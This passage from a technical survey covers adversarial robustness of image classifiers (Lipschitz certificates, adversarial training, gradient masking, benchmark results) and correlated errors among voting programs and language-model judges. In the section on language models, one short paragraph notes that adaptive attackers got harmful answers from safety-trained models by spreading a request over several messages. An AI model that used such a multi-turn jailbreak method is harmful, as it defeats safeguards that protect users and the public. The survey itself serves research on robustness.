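A designer can't get this improvement by shrinking the scores. Dividing every score by 8 lowers L from 8 to 1, but it also cuts the margin from 0.5 to 0.0625, so the guaranteed distance stays at 0.044. Training has to keep L low and the margin wide. Brau and colleagues illustrate this with ResNet-56, an ordinary image classifier, and one photograph from CIFAR-10. The margin was 10.2, but a change of about 0.07 in the worst direction erased it, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A network they limited to L = 1 had a guaranteed distance of about 0.24 on the same photograph.

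The certificate guarantees only that the network's prediction stays the same for every nearby image, so a confidently wrong prediction can also be certified. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and with a certificate of the required size.

### Why preventing overfitting is not enough

*Weight decay*, one of the most common regularisers, adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the training loss, which takes almost no extra computation. It is usually used to prevent overfitting, which means memorising the training examples instead of learning a rule that works on new examples from the same source. Adversarial examples do not come from that source. Brau and colleagues note that these examples take little computation to find but rarely turn up by chance unless the disturbance is large.

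A network can do well on new photographs, and on noisy copies of them, and still fail when an attacker applies a far smaller change in the right direction. To see why, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. A random disturbance typically changes the score by about 1/√3072, or one fifty-fifth, as much as the worst disturbance of the same ℓ2 size.

Weight decay also restrains the wrong quantity, because it penalises the sum of a layer's squared weights rather than its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the layer can enlarge a change in its input. For example, one layer might pass on changes in 100 independent directions at their original size, while another enlarges changes tenfold in one direction and erases them in the other 99. The squared weights add up to 100 in both layers, so weight decay penalises them equally, although the spectral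 norm is 1 in the first and 10 in the second.

### Limiting each layer

*Spectral normalisation*, which Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides each weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that no layer can enlarge a change. The norm takes little computation to estimate, because repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and its transpose aligns it with the direction the matrix stretches most. The drawback is that the division also shrinks signals in the other directions. If a matrix stretches one direction by 4 and the rest by 1, the division reduces the rest to a quarter. Ten such layers can shrink a signal to about a millionth of its size, including the differences that distinguish a cat from a dog.

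An *orthogonal* matrix avoids this problem because it rotates or reflects its input and leaves every length unchanged. In 2017 Cisse and colleagues proposed *Parseval networks*, which add a penalty for each layer that is not orthogonal:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix, the bars denote the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero only for an orthogonal matrix. Because training balances the penalty against the loss, the layers end up close to orthogonal, and the limit on L is only approximate.

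Designers can enforce an exact limit by computing each weight matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. This adds computation to every training step. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) instead start with orthogonal matrices and let each training step move only from one orthogonal matrix to another. They use an approximation that needs at most five extra matrix multiplications per update. It causes small deviations from orthogonality, which they correct once in each pass through the training data.

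These constraints do not widen the margin, so designers often add a loss term that penalises every training example whose margin is below √2 · L · ε, where ε is the distance they want to certify.

### Penalising the gradient

The methods above limit growth everywhere, even for inputs that no one will ever see. A *gradient penalty* limits it only around the training examples. The designer minimises

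loss + λ · |∇ₓ loss|²

where ∇ₓ loss is the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises with each input value. To a first approximation, a disturbance of ℓ2 size ε can raise the loss by at most ε times the length of this gradient. A *Jacobian penalty* does the same for the scores instead of the loss. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each score changes with each input value, and the penalty is λ times the sum of its squared entries.

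Both penalties need extra computation, because training must compute how the gradient changes with the weights. Computing the Jacobian exactly also takes a separate backward pass for every class, or 1,000 passes on ImageNet, although designers can estimate the penalty from a few random directions.

Neither penalty gives a certificate, because that depends on the steepest slope anywhere within reach of an attack, and each penalty measures the slope only at the training examples. A network can keep either penalty low by being flat at each example and steep a short distance away, which is a form of gradient masking.

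### Training on attacks

*Adversarial training* looks for the damage directly. It replaces the loss on each training example with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the permitted limit:

minimise over weights θ: average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is an input, y its correct label, f_θ the network and δ the disturbance. Researchers call this a *min-max problem* because the designer minimises the loss that the attacker maximises.

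Training alternates between altering images to attack the network and training the network on them. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. The attack starts at a random point within 8/255 of the image and takes ten gradient steps, each of which shifts every pixel value by 2/255. The network then takes one training step on the altered images. Each training step therefore takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

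A ten-step attack may not find the worst disturbance, so training minimises a loss that can be lower than the true worst case. Using fewer steps makes this problem more serious. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), networks trained on a one-step attack of size 12/255 learned to withstand only that attack. They still classified 80.23% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but none under a strong attack.

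TRADES, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2019, separates accuracy from stability:

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over |δ| ≤ ε of D(f(x), f(x + δ))

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered inputs. In the second, D measures how far the network's probabilities for the altered input differ from those for the original, whether or not the original answer was right. A larger β makes the network more stable but less accurate on unaltered inputs. Bartoldson and colleagues used β = 5 and ordinary weight decay. Because of the search for δ, TRADES takes about as much computation as adversarial training, and *Auto-ART* (2026) cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings.

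### Defences that only hid their gradients

In 2018 adversarial training was one of many proposed defences, and several others had better published scores. Athalye and colleagues tested which of them worked. Most of the defences they tested masked gradients, and each kind of masking required a different technique to get around it.

Some defences clean up the input with an operation that has no usable gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the operation as usual but treated the image as unchanged when calculating the gradient, an approximation close enough to guide an attack. Other defences pass the input through so many rounds of computation that the gradient explodes or vanishes. For these, Athalye and colleagues rewrote the problem in terms of variables that avoid the long calculation.

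Random defences were a third case. Dhillon and colleagues had proposed pruning activations at random while the network is in use, much as dropout does during training. The gradient then changes from one run to the next, which hinders an attacker who follows it. Averaging the gradient over many runs overcomes this, and reduced the defence's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031, about 8/255. Dropping activations at random had made attacks harder to compute without making the network less sensitive to disturbed inputs.

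Adversarial training remained effective in the same tests, and Athalye and colleagues found no sign of gradient masking in it. Their warning signs are useful for checking any defence: a one-step attack beats one with many steps, random guessing finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses, or an attack with no size limit sometimes fails.

### Scores in 2026

RobustBench is a public ranking of robust image classifiers. It now tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradient. It also accepts results from adaptive attacks and lists each model's lowest known score. According to *Auto-ART*, AutoAttack's designers retested over 50 published defences and found overestimates of robustness of more than 10 percentage points.

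The most robust CIFAR-10 model in *VanillaBench*, Bunzel's July 2026 survey of RobustBench, has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and a *clean accuracy* (accuracy on unaltered images) of 93.6%. It combines adversarial training with *MeanSparse* (2024), which blocks small variations of each activation around its average and needs no further training. On ImageNet, a standard set of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, a billion-parameter model trained adversarially on web images reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% at 4/255 in 2024. The certified results in the table come from Hu and colleagues and are the best for networks with a known Lipschitz constant. Randomised smoothing has done much better on ImageNet at an ℓ2 distance of 1, where Carlini and colleagues (2022) certified about 54%, but its guarantees hold only with high probability.

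| Test set | Type of result | Largest disturbance | Clean accuracy | Accuracy within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | measured under attack | ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | certified | ℓ2 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | certified | ℓ2 108/255 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| ImageNet | measured under attack | ℓ∞ 4/255 | 83.9% | 71.0% |
| ImageNet | certified | ℓ2 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
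| ImageNet | certified | ℓ2 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

The best ordinary networks in Bunzel's survey have a clean accuracy of 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet.

The certified 81.7% is higher than the measured 75.28% but covers much smaller disturbances. An attacker who shifts all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the certified 36/255. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over the image, the certificate covers shifts of only about 0.65/255 per number, less than one step of brightness in an ordinary image file.

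The measured scores could still fall. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out that AutoAttack does not show how close it comes to the worst case. They compared it with a large pool of attacks on 13 models that they had not used to select their own attacks. For ℓ∞, AutoAttack achieved between 98.3% and 99.7% of what the whole pool achieved, measured over all attack sizes, so a sudden collapse like those of 2018 seems unlikely for these models. Scores also depend on the choice of test images. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, attacked ImageNet models on a million web images and found a significant gap between the results and those on the usual test set.

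### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without comparing it with an ordinary network's. Bunzel made this comparison for 186 models. In clean accuracy, the 98 models that defend CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks average 12.0 points below the best ordinary network, and the 30 ImageNet models average 17.9 points below.

Part of the difference comes from older or smaller designs. Robust networks score an average of 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The gap has also narrowed at the top of the ranking, where the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models trail the best ordinary network by 5.9 points. Attempts to close the remaining gap have made modest progress. *Generalist++* (2025) describes a method that raised the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained ImageNet model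 from 64.02% to 65.48% and its robust accuracy by 0.92 points.

Robust training lowers accuracy on clean images, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 99.5% clean accuracy gets every attacked image wrong, while a robust one achieves 93.6% on clean images and 75.28% on attacked ones. The robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of all images are attacks, and few systems face that many. Robust training is therefore most justified where a mistake chosen by an attacker does far more harm than an ordinary one.

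### Disturbances of another kind

A network that withstands many tiny changes may still fail when a few pixels change a lot. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) describes attacks limited to changing 20 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. One of them reduced accuracy to 6.2% in a large network trained against ℓ2 attacks. A smaller network trained on similarly sparse attacks kept 31.9% accuracy.

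Even within one measure, a score from a single attack size can be misleading. Scionis and colleagues varied the attack size and found that 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. A buyer who reads only the standard score could choose the wrong model for resisting a slightly stronger attacker.

Designers can train a network on several kinds of attack at once, but training on one kind can also give some protection against others. The billion-parameter ImageNet model was trained only on ℓ∞ attacks, but it also beat earlier models by about 13 points under two other measures. A Lipschitz certificate holds against every attack method, but only for disturbances that are small in the chosen measure. A rotated photograph may look the same to a person but be too far from the original in ℓ2 to be covered.

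### Loose bounds and faulty certifiers

A global Lipschitz constant describes the network's steepest point, so it can give a very small certificate even for an input around which the network is nearly flat. Multiplying the layers' spectral norms overestimates this constant, which makes the certificate smaller still. Semidefinite programs, a type of optimisation problem, can give tighter bounds by analysing all the layers together. Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025) note in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* that these programs become impractical for large networks. The researchers split the problem into smaller random pieces, one layer at a time.

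Orthogonal layers give a much tighter bound on how far a network can amplify a disturbance, because the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is exactly 1 and no layer shrinks the signal. They also restrict which functions the network can represent, which probably explains some of the lost accuracy on undisturbed inputs. Randomised smoothing imposes a similar bound on any network, but needs many more calculations per answer.

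The software that issues certificates can be wrong. Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler and colleagues, who checked a published certifier with formal proofs and found errors that an attacker could exploit. In one demonstration, it certified a model as robust on 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits, although adversarial examples existed within the certified distance for an even larger share. One general cause of error is that the repeated multiplication used to estimate spectral norms approaches the true value from below, so stopping early gives an L that is too small and a certified distance that is too large. Rounding also matters. Hu and colleagues train in bfloat16 to save time, and Brau and colleagues caution that the certificates then depend on the accuracy of the arithmetic throughout.

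The largest gap is *attention*, which relates each token in a language model to the others. Attention multiplies the input by quantities computed from that same input, so its slope grows without limit as the input grows, and it has no global Lipschitz constant. Hu and colleagues left attention out of their network for this reason. Researchers have designed versions with a bounded slope, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer (a network built around attention) with certificates as large as those for older image networks.

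### Whether scale closes the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks of many sizes on up to 100 million generated images and fitted curves to the results. They then trained their best network on 300 million images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and it reached 74% robust accuracy against changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value. According to the curves, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many as their best network used. They estimated that this would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the graphics processors then in use.

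Part of the remaining gap may come from the attacked images rather than the networks. In a small study, people also classified only about 90% of these images correctly. The attack had changed the others so much that the original label no longer fitted, so a network could only score 100% by disagreeing with people. That makes 90% a more sensible target, but today's best model is still about 15 points below it.

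Scale has helped more on ImageNet. The billion-parameter model used roughly 15 times as much computation as the previous best and gained 11.4 points of robust accuracy. Certified accuracy also rises with size, though unevenly. On 400 ImageNet classes, Hu and colleagues made their network four times as wide and raised certified accuracy at a distance of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Making it four times as deep added less than a point. On CIFAR-10, a larger network improved clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%, because it overfitted the small training set. Adding generated images raised that certified accuracy to 54.9%.

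A comparison in the same paper suggests that training data can matter as much as network size. The paper's largest ImageNet network has 2 billion parameters and a certified accuracy of 41.2% at 36/255. An earlier network with 86 million parameters, trained with additional generated images, reached 40.7%.

### Language models

Models that accept both images and text can use the methods above for the images. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of LLaVA, one such model, in which attacks of 8/255 reduced the captioning score from 100 to 5 with an ordinary image component and from 88 to 39 with a robust one. Because text is discrete, some developers instead carry out adversarial training on the activations in the model's middle layers, which they can change by any small amount. They search for a disturbance to the activations that makes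 the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, then adjust the weights so that it refuses despite the disturbance. Adaptive attackers have still obtained harmful answers from models trained this way, for example by spreading a request over several messages.

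## Voting among models that share mistakes

Regularisation limits the effect of a disturbance, but a model can also be wrong about a clean input. A second model can catch that mistake if it does not make the same one. Software engineers debated how often one version of a program avoids another's mistakes decades before anyone polled language models, because they wanted to use voting to correct for bugs in ordinary programs.

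Running three copies of a program protects against a flipped bit in one of them, but not against a bug in the program, which all three share. In 1977 Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) therefore proposed *N-version programming*. Several teams write the program separately from the same specification, all the versions run on each input, and a voter passes on the majority result. Chen and Avizienis conjectured that separate teams would rarely make the same mistakes.

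Some advocates used this conjecture to argue that each version could be less reliable, and so cheaper to test, because voting would compensate for the lower reliability. One proposal was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and the railway signals around Gothenburg. In the railway system, any disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

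### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the conjecture. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program read a set of radar points, checked fifteen conditions (such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other.

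Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. The sets differed so that testing would not filter the same common mistakes out of every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of another program that had already been through several million tests. They estimated that a million such radar events would correspond to about twenty years of use.

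Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. At least three programs failed on 704 of those inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Knight and Leveson's test statistic for independence was 100.51, where anything above 2.33 was enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

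About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Four students had compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact mathematics but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Other students had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. If they do, the angle at one of the points is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. One of the resulting programs failed 231 times and another 37 times, and every input that made the second program fail also made the first fail. The common faults turned up at both universities, so a shared teacher cannot explain them.

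Two programs can fail on the same input without sharing a bug. In later work, Knight and Leveson found coincident failures caused by faults in unrelated parts of the code that happened to be triggered by the same inputs. Counting identical bugs therefore understates how often two versions will fail together.

Avizienis and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. They objected that the programs were small, that the testing was thin and that the students had followed a "casual programming process" instead of the disciplined method the critics recommended. In their own six-version study, they had found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 removed before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that no failure rates had been published for the six-version study, so it could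 not have tested whether the versions failed independently. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, which left the versions little room to differ.

The most convincing part of the reply is a replication in which a NASA-led group tested 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently. These programs came from a process much like the one the critics favoured, and one of the critics belonged to the group. The objection about size still has some merit, since every program in these studies was short, and Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other problems. As late as 2005, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, by Cai, Lyu (one of the earlier critics) and Vouk, described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate.

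### Hard inputs and the Eckhardt–Lee result

Two teams can work in complete isolation and still produce programs that fail together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why. Imagine all the versions that programmers might write for a given task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. If two teams each draw a version from this pool at random, the chance that both versions fail on that particular input is θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs the system will meet, this becomes

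P(both fail) = average of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The square of the mean is what independence would give. The variance is the penalty for having some inputs that are harder than others.

Suppose half of all versions fail on each of the hardest tenth of inputs, and none fail on the rest. The mean of θ is then 0.05, so a version fails on 5% of inputs on average. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.25% of inputs. In fact both fail on 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, or 2.5%, which is ten times as many. When one version fails, the input must be a hard one, so the other has a 50% chance of failing too, instead of the usual 5%.

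Programs would fail independently only if every input were equally hard. Low failure rates are no evidence of independence, because even very reliable programs can fail on the same inputs.

Uneven difficulty also determines whether a majority vote is worth using. In each row of the table, a single version fails on 5% of inputs, and only how those failures are distributed changes. The figures follow from Eckhardt and Lee's formula for majority votes.

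| Inputs on which versions can fail | Share of versions that fail on them | Majority of three fails | Majority of very many fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 5% | 0.7% | almost never |
| one in 5 | 25% | 3.1% | almost never |
| one in 10 | 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| one in 12 | 60% | 5.4% | 8.3% |

When most models in the pool get an input wrong, adding voters from the pool makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. If no input is misjudged by more than half of the pool, a vote is on average at least as accurate as a single model. Knowing that a typical model is right 95% of the time is not enough to tell whether voting will help, because the models may make their mistakes on the same inputs.

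Eckhardt and Lee also worked through a case they considered realistic, in which versions fail on 0.02% of inputs on average. Using five versions cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, compared with more than 100,000 if the versions had failed independently. Getting below one failure in a billion took seventeen versions, rather than the five needed with independent failures. They had to assume the distribution of difficulty because nobody had measured one, so the exact numbers matter less than the size of the gap.

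Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent in systems that must almost never fail. It would take too many tests. To be 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, and for once in a billion uses it would take about 4.6 billion.

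### Forcing the versions to differ

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that every team draws from the same pool. A manager can instead make the teams use different programming languages, algorithms or testing methods, so that each team finds different inputs hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to this *forced diversity*. If methods A and B have difficulty functions θ_A and θ_B, then

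P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Versions written with different methods can fail together less often than independent versions would, because the covariance between the two methods' failure rates across inputs can be negative. For versions written with the same method, the corresponding term is a variance, which cannot be negative. Suppose half of the versions written with method A fail on one tenth of the inputs, half of those written with method B fail on a different tenth, and there are no other failures. Versions from each method fail on 5% of inputs on average, but a version from A and a version from B never fail on the same input. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.25% of inputs.

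It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that the covariance was positive in the Knight–Leveson data and negative in an experiment with deliberately planted errors, which they call contrived. They add that developers seldom know which inputs a method makes hard. If one method produces much worse programs than the other, a pair with one version from each may fail together more often than two versions made with the better method.

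When a system fails only if both of its versions fail, building them with two equally good methods is never worse on average than building both with the same method. Majority voting has no such guarantee, and a vote can fail more often than a single version. Suppose three separate groups of inputs each make up 1% of the total. Version A fails on groups 1 and 2, version B on groups 2 and 3, and version C on groups 1 and 3. Each version fails on 2% of inputs, but two of the three are wrong in every group, so the vote fails on 3%.

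Airbus used separately developed versions of software in the A320, but Boeing decided against this for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the conversations in which software and system engineers catch mistakes in the requirements. Those mistakes would reach every version.

### How many votes a panel is worth

The theory describes random draws from a pool, but a designer usually has particular models in hand and can measure how they fail. If two components fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

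P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

where ρ is the correlation coefficient between their failures. It is 0 when they fail independently and 1 when they fail on exactly the same inputs. Take two models that are each wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions, with ρ = 0.5. The square root is 0.09, so both are wrong on 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5% of questions, instead of the 1% that independence would give. Someone who treats disagreement as a warning would catch 45% of either model's mistakes, and not the 90% that two independent models would allow.

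For larger panels there is a similar calculation. When n voters are about equally reliable and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the average of their votes is as noisy as the average of a smaller number of independent votes:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Nine voters whose errors have a pairwise correlation of ρ = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent voters. Adding more voters raises this number towards a limit of 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

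Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine language models from seven developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models read pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges worth 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise the total above about 2.6. Five judges provided 1.96 votes, so the other four added only 0.22.

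All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were right 90.9% of the time. On MNLI, the panel scored 72.0% and its best member 71.8%. On two related datasets, the best member outscored the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Kohli estimated that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% on MNLI. More elaborate voting methods, including some that gave better judges more weight, closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the right answers.

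The right answer in these datasets is whatever most of 100 human annotators chose, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which the annotators were divided. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. But ambiguity probably isn't the full explanation, because the panel was also worth only 2.0 votes on RewardBench, where the task is to judge which of two replies is better.

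The effective number of votes also has the weakness of relying on a single coefficient, ρ. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one coefficient could capture how failures coincide. In the third row of the table above, ρ is about 0.47 and a vote of three gains nothing. Now suppose that 2.5% of inputs defeat every version, and that versions fail independently on 2.6% of the rest. A single version again fails on 5% of inputs, and ρ is almost the same, at 0.49. But a vote of three now cuts the failure rate to 2.7%, because it removes most of the independent failures. The formula measures how much independent information a panel contains, but measuring the panel's accuracy requires running the vote.

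### When models choose the same wrong answer

If a question has more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can be right even when most voters are wrong, as long as the wrong voters disagree with each other. For example, four voters who choose the right answer beat five whose wrong answers are split three to two. The vote's accuracy therefore depends partly on how often models that are wrong give the same wrong answer.

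Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used two public leaderboards to measure how often models make the same mistakes. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions have ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

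People who write multiple-choice tests try to make some wrong options tempting, so some of the models' agreement on wrong answers beyond what random choice would produce must come from the questions. The result of a vote is still wrong when the question caused the majority's mistake.

The same thing happened with more recent models in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026), in which Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models. A majority vote of all 15 scored 0.843, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.905. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the right answer is present among the models' responses but that voting cannot extract it, because models that fail on a question tend to fail in the same way. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong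 chose the same wrong option.

The 98.4% is about what random guessing would produce. Each question had four options, so at least one of 15 random guesses would be right on 1 − 0.75¹⁵, or 98.7%, of questions. The figure therefore cannot show how much the models know between them, but it does set an upper limit on what any method of choosing among their answers could achieve. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites a 2026 paper by Chen for the general result that how often all the models fail at once limits the gain from combining them.

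Another reason the vote scored below the best model has little to do with correlation. The panel included models that scored as low as 0.577, and their votes counted as much as Gemini's. A vote among only the four strongest models, which all scored above 0.85, would have been a fairer comparison with the best one, but Manrique and colleagues don't report one.

### Developer, architecture and accuracy

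A designer who wants models that fail differently might choose them from different companies. Kim and colleagues estimated how much this helps by relating how often each pair of models agreed to what the pair had in common. The table gives the percentage-point change in how often two models choose the same wrong answer. The last row adds up their separate estimates for each model's accuracy and for the combination.

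| What the two models have in common | Hugging Face (average 42%) | Helm (average 60%) |
|---|---|---|
| Same developer | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same architecture | +7.6 | not estimated |
| Both more accurate than average by one standard deviation | +5.0 | +13.5 |

Choosing models from different developers reduces agreement, but on Helm the effect is small compared with that of accuracy. This is a problem for anyone building a panel, because the most accurate models are also those whose mistakes overlap most. Kim and colleagues cite a similar finding from Goel and colleagues' 2025 paper *Great Models Think Alike*, which used a measure that adjusts for accuracy and accounts for the probabilities that models give to each option.

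One possible reason is that better models have stopped making the easy, idiosyncratic mistakes, so most of their remaining mistakes are on questions that mislead every model. Knight and Leveson considered the same explanation for their programs, suggesting that testing may catch the bugs unique to one program and leave the shared ones.

Manrique and colleagues also found that models group by ability more than by developer. Claude Opus 4.5 answered more like Gemini than like Claude Sonnet 4.5. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because they also counted agreement on right answers. Two models that each score 90% must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they share no mistakes.

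None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training data. Models from one developer probably share much of their data, and models from different developers probably share some, because they learn from the same public web. Some of the apparent effect of a different developer or architecture may therefore come from different data. Separating the two would require models that differ only in their training text.

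Lowering the correlation between models' errors can have little effect on how often they make the same mistake. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often pairs of models accepted the same false claim, using 15 open-weight models from five families. They inferred each model's verdict from its activations, using a simple classifier called a *probe*. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

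The formula for two components failing together explains why. If a model is wrong on 10% of claims and a partner from its own family is also wrong on 10%, with ρ = 0.36, both are wrong on 4.2% of claims. With a partner from another family that has ρ = 0.26 but is wrong on 15%, both are wrong on 4.3%. The less similar partner is no better as a check, because its higher error rate cancels the benefit of its lower correlation. The rate of shared mistakes ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs in the study, so measuring a particular pair is far more informative than knowing which companies made the models.

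### Where a vote still helps

Most of the disappointing results compare a panel with its best member, but people who have to choose a model in advance do not know which one that will be. In Kohli's tests the best judge on MNLI was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, while on one of the other datasets it was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Someone who had picked Claude because of that result would have scored 68.3% on MNLI, compared with 72.0% for the panel and 67.5% for the average judge. In the Colombian test the 15 models averaged about 0.75, and the vote beat 11 of them.

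This probably explains much of the conflict in the literature. Kohli describes a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller models did better than single large judges on six datasets, but notes that the study compared the panels with the average judge. Voting helps protect against having picked a poor model, but a user with enough labelled examples to identify the best model for the task may do better using that model alone.

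Voting had a clearer benefit for the programs of the 1980s. In the Knight–Leveson experiment, a single version failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on 0.004%, about 17 times less often. For three equally reliable versions that failed independently, the figure would have been about 0.00015%. In the NASA experiment, using three versions reduced the average failure rate from 0.6% to 0.02%. Voting therefore worked well in both experiments, but far less well than the independence formula predicted. These are averages, and as Littlewood and colleagues point out, some groups of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

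Voting worked better there than among language models partly because the programs were more reliable. Inputs on which several versions failed were very rare, and no more than eight of the 27 failed on any one input. Kohli's judges, by contrast, were all wrong together on one item in twenty.

Another way to get different mistakes is to give the same model varied inputs. Littlewood and colleagues describe a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. The computers survived 82% of the failures caused by software, because many bugs appeared only in a particular state of the machine. Ammann and Knight took inputs that had made the Knight–Leveson programs fail, changed them slightly and ran the programs again. The chance of another failure ranged from zero to 99%, depending on the fault. The method works well for bugs that affect a narrow range of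 inputs, but hardly at all for a misunderstanding that affects a wide range.

When one language model is asked the same question many times, its answers vary even less. Taking the majority answer often improves accuracy because it removes mistakes caused by randomness in how the model chooses tokens, but it cannot remove a mistake that the model makes consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which an older OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, answered graduate-level science questions 50 times each. In 77% of cases at least 80% of its answers agreed, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Shuffling the options showed that some of this consistency came from a preference for certain positions in the list.

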